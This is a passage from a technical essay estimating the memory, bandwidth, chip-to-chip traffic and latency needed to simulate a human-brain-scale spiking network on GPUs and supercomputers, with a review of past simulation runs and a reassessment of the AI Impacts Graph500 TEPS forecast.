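Of the three uncertain factors, only how often the machine reads an average stored byte affects whether capacity or bandwidth is the tighter limit. If each synapse takes eight bytes instead of one, traffic rises eightfold, but so does the memory the network needs. It then takes 4,000 chips to hold the network, and together they have eight times the bandwidth, so the share in use is still 2.5%. The same happens if the brain has ten times as many synapses. The builder runs out of capacity first if the average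 read rate per byte is below the chip's ratio of bandwidth to capacity, and runs out of bandwidth first if it is above. For firing rates between 0.1 and 2 spikes per second, event-driven reading uses between 0.25% and 5% of the bandwidth, or up to 10% if every event also writes a weight back.

A GPU's memory is a poor match for this kind of network. HBM is expensive because it is fast, but a network that reads each synapse about once per second needs only about one byte per second of bandwidth for each byte of capacity. A recent high-end server CPU can move roughly half a terabyte per second to and from ordinary DRAM, so with 500 gigabytes installed it would have about the right ratio at a much lower price per byte.

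#### Running faster than biology

All of these figures assume the network runs at the speed of a brain, with a real-time factor of 1. A builder might want it to run faster, because neuroscientists who study learning or development need to simulate months or years, and an AI that thought faster than a person would be more useful. Speeding up the network multiplies the memory traffic but doesn't change the number of stored weights.

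| Speed relative to a brain | Event-driven traffic, bytes/s | Chips needed | Clock-driven traffic, bytes/s | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁴ | 500 (capacity) | 10¹⁶ | 1,250 (bandwidth) |
| 10 | 10¹⁵ | 500 (capacity) | 10¹⁷ | 12,500 (bandwidth) |
| 100 | 10¹⁶ | 1,250 (bandwidth) | 10¹⁸ | 125,000 (bandwidth) |

With event-driven reading, the network can run at up to 40 times biological speed without extra chips, provided that messages between chips can keep up. At that speed, a simulated year would take nine days. Beyond it, the number of chips grows in proportion to the speed. The limit falls to 20 times biological speed if neurons fire twice per second and rises to 400 times if they fire once every ten seconds. The clock-driven network already needs extra chips at biological speed and would have to slow to 0.4 times that speed to fit on 500 chips.

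The spare bandwidth could instead be used to run several copies of the network at normal speed, all sharing one stored set of weights. Forty copies would use all the bandwidth of the 500 chips, or 12.5 chips per copy. Sharing the weights saves storage space, but unlike batching it saves little bandwidth, because the copies rarely use the same weight at the same moment.

#### Traffic from the neurons themselves

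The 2.5% figure counts only the weights. A simulator also has to read and write the neurons' voltages and the buffers that collect their incoming signals. In the small cortical microcircuit these data fit on the processor chip, but the reference network has a million times as many neurons. If a neuron's voltage, input current and recovery timer each take four bytes, the 172 million neurons on one reference chip need about 2 gigabytes, far more than a GPU's cache can hold.

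Reading and writing those 12 bytes once per millisecond for every neuron requires 2.1×10¹⁵ bytes per second of memory traffic. The program can calculate in finer time steps without adding traffic if it advances a neuron several steps each time it fetches the neuron's data, as long as no unexpected spike can arrive between those steps. Skipping neurons that have received no input would save little, because the average neuron receives more than one spike per millisecond.

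The input buffers can create even more traffic. In the worst case, the chip reads a whole burst and writes it back for each synaptic event, which moves 64 bytes per event, or 6.4×10¹⁵ bytes per second.

| Traffic, bytes/s | One byte per synapse, 500 chips | Eight bytes per synapse, 4,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Synapse lists, in whole bursts | 1.2×10¹⁵ | 2.8×10¹⁵ |
| Neurons, once per millisecond | 2.1×10¹⁵ | 2.1×10¹⁵ |
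| Input buffers, worst case | 6.4×10¹⁵ | 6.4×10¹⁵ |
| Total | 9.7×10¹⁵ | 1.1×10¹⁶ |
| Joint bandwidth of the chips | 4×10¹⁵ | 3.2×10¹⁶ |

An inefficient program could therefore run out of bandwidth on the one-byte network even at biological speed. With eight bytes per synapse, which is more realistic for arbitrary wiring, the same program would use about 35% of the bandwidth. Capacity would still be the tighter limit, but the bandwidth margin would be about threefold, rather than the fortyfold calculated from the weights alone. How much of the theoretical margin remains depends largely on software, because a program that sorted events by target before adding them up could use each memory burst for many events.

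### An estimate in traversed edges per second

In 2015, AI Impacts compared the brain with supercomputers on a communication benchmark. Earlier writers, including Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, had estimated how much computation the brain performs. AI Impacts argued that communication is easier to estimate, because spikes carry most of the brain's long-distance signals and researchers can roughly count them, whereas nobody knows how many "operations" a neuron performs.

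AI Impacts also gave reasons to think that communication is a bottleneck for the brain. Large computers tend to be short of communication capacity, and the group roughly estimated from published figures that the brain uses at least a tenth of its energy on communication. This evidence is suggestive at best, because an organ can use a lot of energy on something without being short of it, and AI Impacts itself noted that a computer with a different architecture might have a different bottleneck.

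#### The Graph500 benchmark

Graph500 ranks computers by how fast they can search a very large graph, which is a set of points called vertices joined by lines called edges. According to SPEC's *854.graph500_s*, Graph500's developers first wrote it to help the US Department of Defense choose computers for data-heavy work, which the arithmetic tests behind the Top500 supercomputer ranking did not measure.

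The benchmark program generates a random list of edges and builds a graph from it. It then picks 64 starting vertices at random and runs a breadth-first search from each. The search finds the neighbours of the starting vertex, then their neighbours, and so on until it has reached every vertex it can. For each vertex, it records the vertex it came from, and a separate step checks that these records form a valid search tree. The score is the number of edges divided by the time, in traversed edges per second (TEPS). The search involves almost no arithmetic, so the computer spends its time looking up scattered addresses and sending messages between processors.

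#### The calculation and the cost forecast

A brain cannot run the benchmark, but its neurons and synapses form a graph, and each spike that crosses a synapse resembles the traversal of an edge. AI Impacts therefore multiplied synapses by firing rate:

(1.8 to 3.2×10¹⁴) × (0.1 to 2 per second) = 0.18 to 6.4×10¹⁴ TEPS

This is the traffic formula without the bytes. The reference network's 10¹⁴ events per second is within the range. The fastest machine on the Graph500 list at the time, the American supercomputer Sequoia, scored 2.3×10¹³. By this measure, the brain was between slightly slower than Sequoia and 28 times faster.

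AI Impacts put the cost of communication at $0.26 per hour for a billion TEPS, so matching the brain would have cost between $4,700 and $170,000 per hour. It then asked when the cost would fall to $100 per hour, about what a well-paid person earns. That required a 47-fold drop from the low estimate or a 1,700-fold drop from the high one. The group guessed that TEPS per dollar would grow tenfold every four years, though it said it was fairly unsure of this rate. The drop would then take between 4 × log₁₀(47) ≈ 7 years and 4 × log₁₀(1,700) ≈ 13 years, which gives a date between 2022 and 2028. (The page's summary rounds the upper figure to 14 years.)

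Grace compared this with the forecasts based on arithmetic. Moravec's estimate implied that brain-equivalent hardware already cost less than $100 per hour, and Kurzweil's implied that it would by about 2019. Measuring communication gave a later date than either, though only by several years. One would expect a later date if computers are worse at moving data than at arithmetic.

#### Where the benchmark and the brain differ

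The comparison relies on several assumptions, most of which AI Impacts stated. It counted only signals between neurons, not communication inside them, so the result could be too low. It assumed that synapses carry spikes at the same average rate as neurons fire them. It also assumed that it doesn't matter which connections carry the most traffic, although a brain that mostly used its short connections would be easier to simulate.

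Each benchmark vertex has 32 edges on average, while a neuron has 3,600 to 6,400 by the group's figures, counting both incoming and outgoing synapses. AI Impacts expected this difference to matter little, because search time depends mainly on the total number of edges. It suggested that the time grows as edges × log(edges), so the logarithm adds only about 7% to the time per edge when the graph grows from 3.5×10¹³ edges to 3.2×10¹⁴. The difference may even make a brain-like graph easier to search, since reading one long list of synapses is more efficient than reading many short ones. Random graphs are also a hard case. If neurons connect mostly to their neighbours, a machine can keep more of the traffic on one chip.

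The network's total size is no longer much of an objection. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku's June 2025 entry on the Graph500 list used a graph of 2⁴³ vertices. At 16 edges per vertex, that graph has 1.4×10¹⁴ edges, more than the number of synapses in the reference network.

Counting a spike as one edge is a weaker assumption. One member of the group expected it to change the result by less than a factor of two, reasoning that precise timing adds only a few bits to a spike. But a search only has to check whether it has already reached a vertex, while a spiking simulation has to read a weight and a delay for every spike and add the weight to the right slot.

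A search can also skip edges. In 2012 Scott Beamer, Krste Asanović and David Patterson published a method that reverses direction once the search has reached much of the graph. The program then checks each remaining vertex's neighbours only until it finds one that the search has already reached. The skipped edges still count toward the score. One entry on the Graph500 list, a single machine with 64 processor cores, scores 1.8 trillion TEPS. Reading one byte per edge at that speed would take 1.8 terabytes per second, several times what such a machine's memory can deliver. A spiking network can't skip inputs in this way, because a neuron's voltage depends on all of them. TEPS scores therefore overstate how many synaptic events a computer could handle, and the group's list of assumptions did not include this error.

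#### How the forecast fared

Fugaku, run by the Japanese institute RIKEN, ranked first on the Graph500 list for the eleventh time in a row in June 2025, with about 204 trillion TEPS (RIKEN, 2025). On the November 2025 list, still the latest on Graph500's website in June 2026, it lost the lead to a cluster of 8,192 H100 GPUs in a commercial data centre in Dallas. NVIDIA reached 410 trillion TEPS on that cluster, which is 17 times Sequoia's score and four times the reference network's event rate, but below the top of the range for the brain.

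The cost forecast has been less accurate. NVIDIA says the run delivered three times the performance per dollar of a comparable entry, but it published no price. Each GPU contributed about 50 billion TEPS, so matching the group's low estimate for the brain would take 360 GPUs, and matching its high estimate would take about 12,800. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU per hour, in line with the cheaper cloud offers of 2025, that would cost between $720 and $26,000 per hour. The low end would fall to $100 per hour only if an H100 rented for 28 cents an hour.

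On the same assumption, a billion TEPS cost about four cents per hour in late 2025, down from 26 cents in 2015. The price fell by a factor of six or seven in a decade, whereas the group's growth rate implied a factor of about 400. The low figure still has not reached $100, although the early end of the forecast was 2022. Meeting the late end would require the price to fall by a further factor of 250 by 2028. Newer GPUs have much more bandwidth than the H100 and should narrow the gap, but probably not by a factor of 250.

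The Dallas run can also be used to roughly check the claim that capacity is the tighter limit. At 50 billion TEPS per GPU, handling the reference network's 10¹⁴ events per second would take 2,000 H100s. With 80 gigabytes per GPU, storing its weights would take 1,250 GPUs at one byte per synapse and 10,000 at eight bytes. Communication is therefore the tighter limit at one byte per synapse, while capacity is tighter at eight, as in the worst-case calculations for the reference chip.

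## How local the connections are, and what that does to traffic between chips

A network that fills hundreds of chips has to send signals between them over links that are slower than the memory beside each chip. The reference network's spare memory bandwidth is useful only if those links can keep up, which depends on what the machine sends when a spike leaves its chip and how many other chips the spike has to reach.

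### Weight reads and spike messages

A builder can store each connection's weight on the chip that holds the target neuron. When a neuron on another chip fires, its chip sends a short message containing the neuron's number, and the target's chip looks up the weights in its own memory. Every weight read is therefore local, however far apart the two neurons are in the brain.

One message can also carry a spike to all of a neuron's targets on a chip. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) describes how the GPU version of NEST does this. Each GPU has a stand-in, called an image neuron, for every remote neuron with targets on that GPU. When the remote neuron fires, its GPU sends one message to each GPU that has an image of it. The receiving GPU then handles the spike as if it were local, using the image neuron's list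 of synapses. Sending one message that the receiver copies to many targets is called multicast, and several neuromorphic chips do it in hardware.

GPUs and custom chips can both store weights next to their target neurons, however the network is wired. The third premise of the argument from memory, that custom chips escape the bottleneck only if connected neurons mostly lie on the same chip, is therefore too strong for weight reads. Locality does matter for spike messages, because it affects how many chips each spike must reach.

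### How many chips each spike must reach

Suppose that any neuron may connect to any other with equal probability. A neuron with K synapses, in a network spread over C chips, then reaches on average

chips reached = C × (1 − (1 − 1/C)^K)

With 500 reference chips and a fan-out of 1,160, the answer is about 450. The reference network produces 8.6×10¹⁰ spikes per second. If each message takes 8 bytes, enough for the neuron's number and the time of the spike, the flow into each chip is

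8.6×10¹⁰ × 450 × 8 ÷ 500 ≈ 6.2×10¹¹ bytes per second

or about 620 gigabytes per second. Each message leads to only two or three one-byte weights, so the machine moves three times as many bytes in messages as it uses in weights. If the wiring is local enough that a spike reaches only 10 chips, the flow falls to about 14 gigabytes per second. Each message then leads to 116 weights, which the chip can read from memory in one run.

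| Chips reached per spike | Messages into each chip | Weights used per message | Memory reads for weights, per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 (random wiring) | 620 GB/s | 2.6 | 2.5 TB/s |
| 100 | 138 GB/s | 12 | 0.7 TB/s |
| 10 | 14 GB/s | 116 | 0.25 TB/s |

The direct links between Blackwell GPUs carry 1.8 terabytes per second, or 900 gigabytes in each direction, so the 620 gigabytes per second from random wiring would fit. But those links join only the GPUs within one server or rack. Between servers, NVIDIA's DGX B200 gives each GPU a 400-gigabit network card, which brings in at most 50 gigabytes per second. The Chinese supercomputer LineShine has faster connections, at 200 gigabytes per second for each two-processor node, according to *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). Random wiring would need about 12 times the capacity of the DGX network and about three times that of LineShine's.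 If each spike went to 10 chips, the messages would use 28% of the DGX network's capacity and 7% of LineShine's.

More efficient messages could let even a randomly wired network run at biological speed. Nearly every spike in such a network has targets in every eight-GPU server, so the machine can send each spike once to each server and copy it there. That cuts the traffic to 86 gigabytes per second for each network card. Each chip can also send a sorted list of the neurons that fired in each millisecond, recording only the gaps between their ID numbers. These gaps average 1,000 and take about 1.5 bytes each, which reduces the traffic to 16 gigabytes per second per card, a third of what the card can carry.

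Random wiring also takes up a lot of memory, which shorter messages don't fix. To find a firing neuron's weights, a chip needs an index of where each neuron's list starts. Under random wiring, each chip holds targets for 90% of the brain's neurons, so a plain index with five bytes per entry would take up almost 400 gigabytes, twice the chip's entire memory. If a spike reaches only 10 chips, the index takes less than 20 gigabytes, even with the neuron's number in each entry. *CORTEX* (2024), which describes a simulator for the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, also reports that random placement uses an unacceptable amount of memory once a model has billions of neurons. The simulator places neurons by brain area instead. In a test on LineShine, Feng and colleagues cut memory use by 35% just by leaving out index entries for neurons with no targets on the chip.

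At a more realistic eight bytes per synapse, the network takes up 4,000 chips. With random connections, each spike then goes to about 1,000 of them and reaches barely more than one synapse on each. Traffic into each chip falls to about 170 gigabytes per second because more chips share the work, but total traffic more than doubles.

Locality matters more for a network without spikes. The clock-driven version of the reference network needs 1,250 chips if every unit sends a one-byte value 100 times a second. With random wiring, each chip would receive about 5 terabytes per second, far more than any of these links can carry. If each unit sent its output to only 10 chips, each chip would receive 69 gigabytes per second.

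These comparisons use the links' top speeds, which require large packets. Feng and colleagues put the necessary size at 4 to 8 kilobytes. Their simulation ran as 294,912 processes, and its average message was only 357 bytes. Sent individually, messages of that size would use about 4% of a link's bandwidth, so they bundled messages that were going the same way. Small messages are less of a problem on a machine with fewer, larger chips. If each spike goes to 10 chips and targets are spread evenly, each of the 500 reference chips would send about 28 kilobytes to every other chip each millisecond.

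### How far axons reach

Builders can reduce messages between chips by putting neurons that often signal to one another on the same chip. *A Low-latency Communication Design for Brain Simulations* (2022) does this with a greedy algorithm that keeps strongly connected neurons on one GPU while balancing the load between GPUs. How well this can work depends on the brain's anatomy.

Most connections in the cortex are short. Pronold, van Meegen and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex*, assume that the probability of a local connection falls exponentially with distance, with a decay constant of 160 micrometres. In uniform tissue, that puts about 95% of a neuron's local partners within a millimetre. *The Capacity for Correlated Semantic Memories in the Cortex* cites a steep decline in connection probability in mouse visual cortex, from 50–80% for adjacent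 neurons to 0–15% at half a millimetre. *Species-specific wiring of cortical circuits for small-world networks* describes some horizontal axons that go further, reaching up to 2 or 3 millimetres in the primary visual cortex of monkeys, cats and several other mammals.

These distances are small compared with the piece of cortex that fits on one chip. The human cortex is a folded sheet of roughly 2,000 square centimetres. If 500 chips shared it equally, each would hold a patch about 20 millimetres on a side. Only a fifth of the neurons in such a patch lie within a millimetre of its border, and even a 3-millimetre axon usually stays inside the patch.

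The remaining connections run through the white matter, the bundles of long axons beneath the cortex. In macaques, about 21% of the neurons that send input to a cortical area lie outside it. This share is smaller in larger brains, and Pronold and colleagues extrapolate to 14% in humans, which leaves 86% of synapses local. The macaque figure omits connections between the hemispheres, so the human estimate may be somewhat low. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* describes the same trend, in which larger brains are sparser and more locally connected because the number of synapses per neuron stays roughly constant.

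Rosen and Halgren (2022), in *An estimation of the absolute number of axons*, estimated the number of long connections more directly. They used brain scans of 1,065 people, which show the relative strength of the pathways between 360 cortical areas. They converted these strengths into numbers of axons using the corpus callosum, the bundle that joins the two hemispheres, because anatomists have counted its axons under the microscope. They estimated that about 2.4 billion axons run between areas. Fewer than 22% of the cortex's pyramidal cells, its main excitatory neurons, can therefore project outside their own area, and fewer than 11% can project beyond the neighbouring one.

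These areas average about 500 square millimetres, slightly more than one chip's patch, so the axon count gives a rough estimate of how much cortical traffic would leave a chip. At one spike per second and 8 bytes per message, 2.4 billion axons carry about 19 gigabytes per second across the whole cortex, or 0.04 gigabytes per second for each of the 500 chips. With the neurons near the edges of patches included, the average cortical spike would reach fewer than two chips, counting its own.

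This figure is probably too low. Rosen and Halgren think their counts for individual pathways are right to within a factor of ten, and scans are poor at detecting the short U-shaped fibres just below the cortex. But the total can't be far too low, because the axons they count already fill about 96% of the white matter's volume. Even if it were ten times too low, a spike would reach only three or four chips. Ten chips per spike is therefore a cautious assumption for the cortex, provided the builder places neurons well.

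Individual neurons can reach much further than average. *Mapping the Function of Whole‐Brain Projection at the Single Neuron Level* traced the axons of a set of mouse cortical neurons and found that they reached 4.8 areas on average, with 21% reaching at least seven. All of these neurons were of a type that projects to other areas, so they don't represent the whole cortex, and a mouse's areas are much smaller than a chip's patch. Primate neurons may also be more selective. *Single-Neuron Projectomes in Macaque Prefrontal Cortex Reveal Primate-Specific Connectivity Principle* (Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2025) reports that single neurons in macaque prefrontal cortex target other regions much more precisely than those in mice.

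A few regions act as hubs. Feng and colleagues derived the wiring of their human-sized model from brain scans. On average, a process holding about 290,000 neurons sent spikes to 19,000 of the 294,912 processes, or 6%, whereas under random wiring it would have sent them to nearly all. The busiest process sent spikes to about 92,000. Average traffic understates the load on the most connected chips, so a builder would have to spread hub regions out or give them faster links. Neurons that release noradrenaline or serotonin are an extreme case, since one axon can branch across much of the cortex, but they add little traffic because they are few. The locus coeruleus, the main source of noradrenaline, has only tens of thousands of neurons in humans.

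In the cerebellum, by contrast, granule cells send their axons in parallel lines a few millimetres along the surface, so most of their spikes would stay on one or two chips. The cerebellum contains four-fifths of the brain's neurons, so the average traffic between chips is probably lower for the whole brain than a study of the cortex alone would suggest.

### Rent's rule

Chip designers have their own way of describing locality. In the 1960s E. F. Rent, an engineer at IBM, noticed a regularity in how many wires leave a block of circuitry. If the block contains n elements, then

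external connections = k × n^p

where k is a constant and p, the Rent exponent, lies between 0 and 1. In a very large random network, p is 1, and a block twice as big has twice as many external connections. If elements connect only to their nearest neighbours, external connections grow with the block's boundary, which gives an exponent of 1/2 on a flat surface and 2/3 in a solid. The rule is an observed pattern that no theory predicts, as *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* points out, and real systems scatter around it.

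Bassett, Greenfield and colleagues (2010), in *Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks in Brains*, measured the exponent in two ways in one computer circuit, in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, and in two maps of the human brain. First they ignored position and repeatedly split each network in half, cutting as few connections as possible, to see how the number of cut connections grew with the size of the piece. Then they placed 5,000 boxes of random size over the physical layout and counted the connections that crossed each box's boundary. They repeated both measurements after rewiring the networks at random.

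| Network | Nodes | Exponent from connections | Same, rewired at random | Exponent from positions | Same, rewired at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer circuit | 440 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| *C. elegans* | 277 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Human brain, MRI | 104 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Human brain, diffusion imaging | 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.93 |

Brains and chips have similar exponents, both higher than the 2/3 of a solid with only nearest-neighbour connections. Bassett and colleagues conclude that brains use some extra wiring to get more complex connections, but lay that wiring out efficiently.

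The exponents based on connections alone are weak evidence of locality, because the error ranges of the real and rewired networks overlap in all four cases. The position-based exponents separate the human brain from a random network more clearly, and they are more relevant to a builder who assigns patches of tissue to chips.

With an exponent of 0.78, putting ten times as many neurons on a chip multiplies its external connections by six, so the number per neuron falls by 40%. Larger chips therefore reduce traffic between chips, but slowly. Moving from 4,000 chips to 500 would cut the external connections per neuron by a bit over a third.

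This calculation extrapolates the rule a long way. The nodes in the human maps are regions of cortex, and the connections are links between regions that were strong enough to pass a threshold. The exponent may differ at the scale of single neurons. *The fractal brain*, a later review, accepts that the rule holds for the worm and for the modules of a fly's brain but treats it as an open question for the mammalian neocortex. Alcalde Cuesta, González Sequeiros and Lozano Rojo (2017), in *A method for validating Rent’s rule for technological and biological networks*, proposed a test that gradually scrambles a network's connections to check the range of sizes over which the rule is valid. The scans by Bassett and colleagues also didn't cover the cerebellum, where they predicted a lower exponent than in the cortex, based on how the cerebellum's white matter grows with brain size.

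### Flat chips and three-dimensional wiring

Axons run through a three-dimensional volume, while a chip's wires run across a flat surface in a few layers. If a flat chip holds N neurons, the number of wires that can cross its midline grows with the length of that line, which is proportional to N^(1/2). In a brain with N neurons, the number of axons that can cross the middle grows with the area of the cut, which is proportional to N^(2/3). The brain's advantage in connections across the middle therefore grows as N^(2/3) ÷ N^(1/2) = N^(1/6).

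In *The Dimensionality Gap*, Mishra (2026) uses this ratio as part of a case against emulating brains on conventional chips. Mishra assumes that each axon crossing the cut carries one message for every synapse, and so multiplies the ratio by a fan-out F of 7,000. A flat machine then needs on the order of N^(1/6) × F extra data movements at each time step. (The abstract gives a much larger bound, N^(2/3) × F, which the derivation doesn't support.) For the human brain, Mishra calculates 4.6 million extra movements per neuron per step and concludes that no realistic engineering progress would make emulating it feasible on flat silicon.

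That number is far too high. The sixth root of 8.6×10¹⁰ is 66, but the preprint uses 660. Multicast also removes the factor of 7,000, since a spike can cross the cut once and branch on the other side, as it does in a real axon. That leaves a factor of 66. Mishra assumes 10¹⁰ firing neurons per second, which gives 6.6×10¹¹ extra movements per second, compared with the preprint's figure of about 10¹² memory transfers per second for a single high-end GPU.

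Even the factor of 66 matters only if each axon needs its own wire. The average axon carries about one spike per second, while an electronic wire can carry billions of bits per second, so millions of axons can share one wire. For example, Rosen and Halgren estimate that the corpus callosum has 260 million axons. At one spike per second, with each spike sent as an 8-byte message, they would produce 2.1 gigabytes of traffic per second. One of the DGX server's 400-gigabit network cards could carry 24 times that traffic. A custom chip with a separate wire for every axon would face the full geometric limit, which is a good reason to share wires instead.

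The bound also applies to a single flat surface, whereas a cluster's cables run through a room in three dimensions. LineShine's switches form a "fat tree", a branching network with extra capacity near the trunk. Designers can make the capacity across the middle of such a network grow in proportion to the number of nodes, but this requires more switches and cables.

Mishra's remedy is to stack layers of neuromorphic circuits and join them with optical links. Stacking L layers multiplies the number of wires across the middle by √L, so 12 layers, as in some HBM stacks, give about 3.5 times as many. Closing a 66-fold gap by stacking alone would take about 4,400 layers, and Mishra concedes that removing heat from more than ten is an unsolved problem. Stacking has other advantages, including shorter wires between memory and processor, but sharing fast wires does much more to ease this limit.

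The preprint's second barrier is memory bandwidth. The preprint calculates that a brain needs 4.8×10¹⁵ bytes per second, about 1,400 times what one H100 GPU supplies. But a cluster of 1,400 GPUs is fairly small by current standards. Storing the weights would take about 30,000 H100s on the preprint's assumptions of 7,000 synapses per neuron and four bytes per weight, so memory capacity is again the tighter limit. Mishra acknowledges that a large enough cluster could overcome all the barriers, and suggests 10⁴ to 10⁶ GPUs, so the objection is about cost.

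Six months after the preprint appeared, Feng and colleagues reported a simulation with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, which uses conventional processors. Like Izhikevich's program, theirs recomputed the synapses instead of storing them. It still had to deliver the spikes, which flat hardware can't do according to the geometric argument.

### Latency and waiting for the slowest chip

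Latency can slow the network even when the links between chips have bandwidth to spare. The brain's own signal delays determine how long the chips can run without communicating. If a spike takes at least 0.1 milliseconds to affect any other neuron, the chips can work independently for 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time before they have to exchange spikes.

At biological speed this is manageable, because LineShine's network takes about one microsecond per hop and there are 100 microseconds between exchanges. The reference network had enough memory bandwidth to run at 40 times biological speed, but the chips would then have to exchange spikes every 2.5 microseconds, which is barely enough time for two hops. Latency would therefore limit the speed-up long before memory bandwidth did.

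Locality also helps here because the shortest connections have the shortest delays. Lober, Diesmann and Kunkel (2026), in *Exploiting network topology in brain-scale simulations of spiking neural networks*, tested this with a modified version of NEST. In their benchmark, delays were at least 0.1 milliseconds within a brain area and at least 1 millisecond between areas. NEST normally assigns neurons to processes in turn, so every process has to exchange spikes with every other at the shorter interval. Lober and colleagues gave each area its own process, so the processes could exchange spikes a tenth as often. On the reference network at 40 times biological speed, the same change would leave 25 microseconds for each exchange.

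Lober and colleagues also found that most of the communication time in NEST was due to processes waiting for one another, rather than to bandwidth or latency. *Telling neuronal apples from oranges* (2019) had projected from a performance model that network latency and memory bandwidth would become severe bottlenecks as simulations grew. But when Lober and colleagues timed the network by itself, on up to 128 nodes, it was much faster than the communication phase of a real simulation. All processes must finish a cycle before any can start the next, so they all wait for the slowest one, and with more processes, at least one is more likely to be unusually slow.

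Suppose the time each process takes per cycle has mean μ and standard deviation σ. With 128 processes, the slowest will on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, so each cycle takes roughly μ + 2.6σ. If the processes synchronise only once every D cycles, their fast and slow cycles partly cancel, and the waiting time per cycle shrinks to 2.6σ/√D. With D = 10, waiting should fall by 68% if cycle times vary independently. It actually fell by 48%, because a slow process often stayed slow for thousands of cycles.

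Placing areas together also made memory reads more regular. More of a neuron's targets sat on the same process, so delivering each spike meant reading through a longer list of synapses before jumping elsewhere in memory. Lober and colleagues predicted 37% fewer irregular reads at 128 processes, and the time spent delivering spikes fell by 25%.

Software can loosen the timing in other ways. In the LineShine simulation, the average connection had a delay of 76 time steps, so Feng and colleagues could send most spikes in the background while the processors calculated. In a related method, *OACM*, Feng, Zeng and colleagues (2026) let processes run ahead for several steps without checking that all spikes have arrived. If a spike arrives late, the program returns the affected neurons to an earlier saved state, recalculates them, and sends "anti-spikes" to cancel any spikes that should not have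 happened. On a model of a marmoset's brain, this and better message handling made the simulation up to 1.4 times as fast as the original *CORTEX* simulator. The method needs extra memory for the saved states, and it works best when few neurons fire in each step, because a late spike then forces the program to redo only a little work.

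## Brain-scale simulations on general-purpose computers

Researchers have run spiking networks with as many neurons as a human brain on ordinary processors and on GPUs. Memory capacity usually determined how many machines they needed, and the speed then depended on how much of the network each machine held. Machines with a large share spent most of their time handling synapses. As the share shrank, they spent a larger fraction of their time exchanging spikes and waiting for one another.

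| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Real-time factor | Likely main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁵ | 27 processors | about 4 million | Memory capacity, then arithmetic |
| NEST on the K computer, 2013 | 1.7×10⁹ | 1.0×10¹³ | 82,944 processors | about 2,400 | Memory capacity |
| Cortical microcircuit in GeNN, 2023 | 77,169 | 3×10⁸ | 1 GPU | 0.27 | Fixed costs of each time step |
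| Digital Brain, 2024 | 8.6×10¹⁰ | 4.8×10¹³ | 14,012 GPUs | — | Spike exchange |
| Macaque visual cortex in NEST GPU, 2025 | 4.1×10⁶ | 2.4×10¹⁰ | 32 GPUs | 15 | Spike exchange |
| Random network in NEST GPU, 2025 | 2.3×10⁸ | 2.6×10¹² | 1,024 GPUs | — | Memory capacity and spike exchange |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9×10⁶ | 2.6×10¹⁰ | 145,728 nodes | — | Updating detailed neurons |
| Human-sized network on LineShine, 2026 | 8.6×10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 18,432 nodes | — | Memory access |

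### Where the time goes in NEST

In *Continuous benchmarking*, Vogelsang, Lober and colleagues (2026) timed four phases of a NEST simulation: updating neurons, collocation, exchanging spikes and delivering them. During collocation, each process sorts its new spikes into the buffers it is about to send. They compared two versions of NEST on the German supercomputer JURECA-DC. The newer version removed many of the points where a process's threads had to wait for one another.

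In one test, on a random network with 90,000 neurons and a billion synapses per node, delivery time fell by 45% and total simulation time by 26%. If the other phases took the same time as before, delivery accounted for nearly 60% of the older version's simulation time. This only partly supports the view that scattered memory reads limit the program's speed. The change reduced waiting between threads without moving the synapses in memory, so some of the time that looks like slow memory access in a timing chart is spent coordinating threads.

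Arithmetic seems to matter much less. When synapses learn from the timing of spikes, the program has to calculate an exponential function for each weight change. Vogelsang and colleagues replaced the calculation with a table of ready-made values, and delivery time fell by only about 5%. (The table itself costs memory reads, so this slightly understates the price of the arithmetic.)

Delivery was the main cause of delay on large numbers of nodes in the older version, but in the newer one communication takes up more of the time as the number of nodes grows. SPEC included NEST in its CPU benchmark suite in May 2026, according to EBRAINS's *NEST in the New SPEC Benchmark Suite* (2026), so makers of ordinary processors may now pay more attention to this kind of program.

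### The first billion-neuron runs

Memory set the size of the early simulations. Around 2010, IBM simulated a network it described as 4.5% of a human brain on a Blue Gene supercomputer. Scientific American's *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain* (2011) reports that the machine had 147,456 processors with one gigabyte of memory each. Divided among 4.5% of the reference network's synapses, that memory is about 33 bytes per synapse, close to what NEST needs.

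In 2013 a team led by Markus Diesmann at Germany's Jülich research centre used NEST to simulate 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses on Japan's K computer. RIKEN, which operated the machine, reported that simulating one second of brain activity took 40 minutes on 82,944 processors. The team connected the neurons at random because it wanted to test the computer, not to learn about the brain. Dice Insights' *Supercomputer launches world's largest neuronal network simulation* (2013) puts the network at 1% of the brain's, although it had a tenth of the reference network's synapses. The figures differ because the brain's synapse count is uncertain, and 1% is right if a brain has 10¹⁵ synapses.

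Diesmann predicted then that exascale computers, which perform at least 10¹⁸ operations per second, would make a whole-brain simulation possible, and hoped to have them within a decade. The prediction was about right for the number of neurons and synapses, but it did not cover speed. A network with ten times as many synapses as the 2013 one would also need to run 2,400 times faster than that one did to run in real time.

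### One microcircuit, faster than real time

The small cortical microcircuit has become a standard race between simulators. When researchers published the model in 2014, a second of activity took several minutes to simulate. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, collected the results since then:

| Year of study | Simulator | Machine | Real-time factor | Energy per synaptic event (microjoules) |
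|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | NEST | 12 nodes | 2.47 | 9.9 |
| 2018 | NEST | 3 nodes | 4.58 | 5.8 |
| 2018 | GeNN | 1 V100 GPU | 1.84 | 0.47 |
| 2022 | NEST | 2 nodes | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 2022 | NEST | 1 node | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2023 | NEST GPU | 1 RTX 4090 GPU | 0.39 | 0.10 |
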